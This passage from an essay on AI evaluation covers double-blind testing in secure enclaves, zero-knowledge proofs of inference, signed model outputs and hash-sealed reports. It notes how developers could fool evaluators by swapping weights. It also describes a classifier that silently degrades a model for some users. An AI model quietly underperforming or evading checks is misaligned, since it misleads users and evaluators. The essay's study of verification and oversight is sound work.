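Few people will read a statement of that length, so the evaluator should also write a short version before the developer's press office writes one. For Company A, it might read "Qualified opinion: about a 1 in 2,000 risk until July 31, with one of four evaluators dissenting and no opinion on safety research."

American companies need an auditor's written consent before they include its report in the documents for a share offering. A contract for an AI evaluation could require similar consent for any use of the evaluator's name in marketing, securities filings or evidence to a legislature. It could also set these rules:

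- The developer quotes the short version whole, with a link to the full statement.
- It uses the evaluator's own verb. If the evaluator mainly read documents, the developer does not write "tested".
- It does not cite the evaluator in support of a claim outside the stated scope, such as the safety of a later model.
- If it calls the evaluator's findings "consistent" with its own, it says how much of the evidence it supplied.
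- It stops using the opinion in new material once the opinion lapses, and marks older pages as out of date.
- The evaluator can publicly correct a misleading quotation within two working days, without asking permission.

Most of these rules would have little effect without the last one, because an evaluator that needs the developer's approval to object publicly to a misquotation will usually object in private, after customers have read the misquotation.

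## Can cryptography reduce the trust placed in an evaluator?

Readers have to trust that an evaluator ran the tests it describes and reported the results correctly. Technical methods can let them check part of this. At best, these methods can show that a stated test ran on a stated model and gave a stated result, without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. A much simpler method can show that nobody has altered a report since a certain date.

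In an ordinary test, one side has to expose something valuable. A developer that hands over a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, risks their theft. An evaluator that sends its questions through the developer's normal service reveals them to the developer, and they may end up in the next model's training data, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models.

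### The double-blind test of Gemini

In a *double-blind evaluation*, the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and the developer cannot see the questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had taken part in the first such evaluation to use a proprietary model of roughly frontier class.

Google supplied the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models, and the code that runs it. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, supplied questions from its AILuminate safety benchmark on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had ever processed these questions. AVERI, a nonprofit research institute where Miles Brundage works, used them to test the model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private questions about harmful content in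 a Singaporean context. OpenMined, another nonprofit, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the exchange.

The computation ran in a *secure enclave* on Google's cloud. An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything it holds in memory, so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. Trask and colleagues describe the general procedure, which goes roughly as follows:

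1. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power over it.
2. The chip computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint, of the software in the enclave. It signs the hash with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip. Each party checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects, a step called remote attestation.
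3. The developer uploads its weights and code, and the evaluator uploads its questions and code.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may black out passages that contain trade secrets, if software confirms that those passages use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
5. Once both parties approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they agreed should have it.

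According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI and the Singapore institute could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses to the MLCommons questions.

The technical report gives no scores, so the public learned that the method works but not how safely Gemini answered. The report also doesn't say how much the method cost. Trask and colleagues say it adds less than 5% to the computing required, but that figure comes from Nvidia, which makes the main chip, and they did not measure it in the pilot. They say the bigger burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

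Two years earlier, the same idea had worked only on a toy problem. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a trial with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). Anthropic used GPT-2, a five-year-old open model, in place of one of its own, and the test had five questions.

### What the participants still had to trust

An enclave protects its users as long as the chipmaker and the cloud provider do not work together against them. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer, so AVERI had to trust Intel's and Nvidia's chips to keep Google out of its own computer. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this requires more trust in Google.

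Using a different cloud provider would have removed this conflict, but Google would have had to put its weights on another company's machines. Whoever owns the building also has physical access to the chips. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, warns that enclaves typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

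AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code. The check on blacked-out passages works only if the code is built from open-source functions, and Google's engineers judged that rewriting Gemini's proprietary functions would be too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement, which was a reasonable compromise for a demonstration. A government testing a model with classified questions might refuse it.

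The evaluators also had to take Google's word that the weights they tested were the ones behind the Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that customers use. The chip's signature covers the software in the enclave but not the weights, which Google supplied separately and kept private. Google had little reason to cheat in a pilot that published no scores, but a developer whose release date depended on the result could upload a safer model than the one it planned to release.

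Software flaws are easier to deal with because the signature identifies the version. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a similar proposal, points out that this lets people revoke a version found to be vulnerable.

Model size is currently an obstacle. The pilot used a single Nvidia chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The AViD summary says that the weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes and that current enclaves are generally impractical for them. Just storing two terabytes of weights would take 25 such chips, and the connections between them would also need encryption.

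The pilot did more to protect Google and the evaluators from each other than to inform anyone else. An insurer that doubts AVERI's competence still can't see the questions or how strictly AVERI's staff marked the answers. The evaluator could publish a hash of its questions before the test and the questions themselves once it retires them. The insurer could then check that the published questions were the original ones and judge how good they were.

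### Proving that a warhead is real

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In principle, it could identify a model without requiring trust in a chipmaker. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a physical version, which is the easiest to follow.

Inspectors can count covered warheads, as they did under New START, but a count doesn't show whether an object a country offers to dismantle is a real warhead or a dummy. An image of the inside would show which it is, but would also reveal the design. In the proposed scheme, the inspected country, or host, presents the object next to a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. They send neutrons through each, and a grid of detectors behind it counts the neutrons that get through.

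The raw counts would form an image the inspector is not allowed to see, so the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count that cancels out the image. Suppose 300 neutrons reach one spot behind a real warhead and 450 reach another. The host preloads the first detector with 700 and the second with 550, so both finish at 1,000. If the inspected object matches the reference, every detector finishes at about 1,000 and the inspector sees a blank picture. Otherwise, some detectors finish too high or too low.

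The host could try to hide a dummy by preparing a special set of detectors for it. Suppose the dummy lets 450 neutrons through at the first spot instead of 300. The host needs a detector preloaded with 550 behind the dummy and one preloaded with 700 behind the real warhead. But the inspector chooses at random which set goes behind which object. If the inspector swaps them:

real warhead: 300 + 550 = 850

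dummy: 450 + 700 = 1,150

Neither total is 1,000, so the inspector catches the host. A cheating host has a one in two chance of passing one round, and about a one in 1,000 chance of passing ten. The inspector never learns the figure of 300. Both sides still have to agree that the reference warhead is genuine, perhaps because the inspector picked it at random from a deployed missile.

### Proving which model answered

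Proofs about AI models use the same two ingredients, a secret that one side fixes in advance and a random choice by the other that a cheat cannot prepare for. In the design by Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a provider publishes a *commitment* to its model. This is a string of characters that fixes the weights and hidden instructions without revealing them. After the model answers a customer, a program proves that randomly chosen pieces of the calculation were correct for that model. If a share f of the work is wrong and the proof covers k random pieces:

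chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − f)^k

A check of ten randomly chosen pieces will find no errors once in 1,024 attempts if half the work is wrong. If only a tenth is wrong, checking ten pieces will find no errors 35% of the time, but checking 100 will find none about once in 38,000 attempts.

Song mainly worries about providers who save money by secretly using a cheaper model, which makes most of the calculation wrong. With the default settings, a provider could get nearly half of the calculation wrong and still pass. That may be good enough for a customer who wants the model they paid for, but it is less reassuring against sabotage, since a small change to a model might make it dangerous. Lowering the tolerance from a half to a tenth takes more than six times as many samples.

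Proofs are slow even for small models. Song's prototype took 450 seconds on a graphics chip to produce a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and Song has yet to prove that this version keeps everything secret. Faster designs sacrifice some certainty or secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the time from minutes to milliseconds by relying on statistical differences between models instead of a full proof. *Sable* (2026) checks every bit of the output, but a company that used the current version on a closed model would expose the model's weights.

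### Anthropic's signed outputs

Anthropic has built something related for its own security. Its *Previous goals* (2026) records a plan to develop a prototype of "provable inference" by September 30. Inference is the running of a trained model, and the company defined provable inference as reliably and provably signing a model's outputs so that anyone checking them could attribute them to a specific set of weights. Anthropic feared that very sophisticated attackers might one day break in and modify a model after training, to sabotage the company's work or use the model for their own ends.

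On October 19, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reported that the prototype worked on production systems. Anthropic had also started signing all of its internal token traffic, which had caught one rare, harmless glitch. Anthropic now calls the work "inference verification" because it thinks there are several ways to be confident about where outputs come from, and that "provable inference" suggested too narrow an approach.

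The update describes an internal check and mentions neither zero-knowledge proofs nor any way for outsiders to verify a signature. An internal check makes sense if the threat is an intruder, but it isn't enough for a rival or regulator who suspects Anthropic itself, because Anthropic controls the signing system. Song makes the same objection to signed receipts in general, since the company suspected of cheating issues them.

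Signatures could still help METR's team inside Anthropic. If the team recorded which weights produced its test results, it could later use signatures to check whether staff or customers were using the same weights. It would first have to examine the signing system, but that is one system instead of thousands of outputs.

Two systems with the same weights can behave differently. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* recounts that the system card for Anthropic's Fable model, published in June, described a classifier on top of the model. If the classifier detected that someone was using Fable to develop frontier language models, Fable's performance would silently get worse. An evaluator could therefore test the right weights and get results that don't hold for some users. A proof would have to cover the classifier and any other software around the model, but Song leaves external classifiers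 out of the first version.

### Sealing a report

Evaluators could adopt a simpler method immediately, at almost no cost. After finishing its full report, an evaluator publishes a hash of it and deposits the text with a custodian. If the text becomes public years later, anyone can use the hash to check that it is the original.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and even the smallest change to the file produces a completely different string. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown long text from its SHA-256 hash, or to find a second text with the same hash.

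Suppose the evaluators of the invented Company A finish their full report in May 2027. It has 40 sections, including the two passages that the company removed from the public version, on training costs and on a weakness in its monitoring. They then do the following:

1. They add a long random number to each section and hash each section separately.
2. They put the 40 hashes in a list, hash the list, and print that final hash in the public statement.
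3. They deposit the report, the random numbers and the list with a custodian, such as a law firm or a national archive. The custodian repeats the calculation and confirms publicly that the hashes match.

In 2029, Company A has a serious accident, and the deposit agreement allows a parliamentary committee to see section 12, on monitoring. The custodian hands over that section, its random number and the list of hashes, but keeps the other 39 sections secret. The committee's staff hash the section and find the result in twelfth place on the list. They hash the list and get the string printed in 2027. If anyone had changed "serious weakness" to "weakness" in the meantime, the first comparison would have failed.

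The random numbers prevent guessing. Without them, a competitor who wanted the training cost could write out the section with every cost from $1 million to $5 billion, in steps of $1 million, and hash each version. A laptop could hash all 5,000 versions in well under a second.

Both the hash and the custodian are needed. Nobody can recover a lost report from its hash, and without a published hash, the public would have to trust the custodian not to have changed the report. The custodian is another target for thieves, so the evaluators should encrypt the deposited report and leave the key with someone else.

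Byrne's committee had to ask Anthropic for METR's report, even though Anthropic had redacted it. If METR had published a hash of the unredacted version in November, the committee could have checked any copy it received from Anthropic against the hash, without METR disclosing any of the text.

An evaluator could cheat by sealing two reports, one calling a system safe and one calling it dangerous, and later opening whichever turned out to be right. A public register with one numbered entry per evaluation would prevent this. Hash functions can also become less secure with age. In 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch institute, produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the algorithms affected by the weaknesses they announced on December 5, 2026, so a cautious evaluator might publish hashes from two unrelated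 functions.

Evaluators can commit cryptographically to their plans as well as their conclusions. If an evaluator publishes a hash of its list of intended tests before it gets access, anyone who later receives the list can verify it against the hash and see which tests are missing from the report. METR chose to disclose that Anthropic had dropped its check on the division of computing power, but another evaluator might not disclose something similar.

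A sealed report makes leniency riskier for the evaluator only if somebody is likely to open it. The deposit agreement could require the custodian to show a random sample of reports to a second reviewer after two years.

### What no proof can check

These methods could have helped with part of METR's November assessment of Anthropic. METR relied on Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models and did not rerun the tests. An enclave large enough for those models could have run a few of the benchmarks and signed the scores, which would have removed much of the need to trust Anthropic's figures. But METR's estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration came from weighing ambiguous records and interviews. A hash can show that nobody has edited an interview transcript, but not that the employee spoke frankly or that METR drew the right conclusion.

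The choice of test can matter more than the evaluator's honesty. As in the earlier Bayesian example, a pass from an honest evaluator means little if the test misses most risky systems. A signature from an enclave might even make matters worse if customers took it as evidence that the test was good.

A proof about one computation can't verify a pacing commitment by itself, because it doesn't cover computations elsewhere. A developer could prove what ran in one data center while training a larger model in another. Researchers at the AViD workshop discussed proofs of how much computing a training run used, and sensors that infer a data center's activity from its power consumption. The workshop summary suggests that outside measurements are likely to be harder for a hostile government to manipulate than attestations from chips inside its own buildings. To check the commitment, a rival would still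 have to know where all the data centers are.
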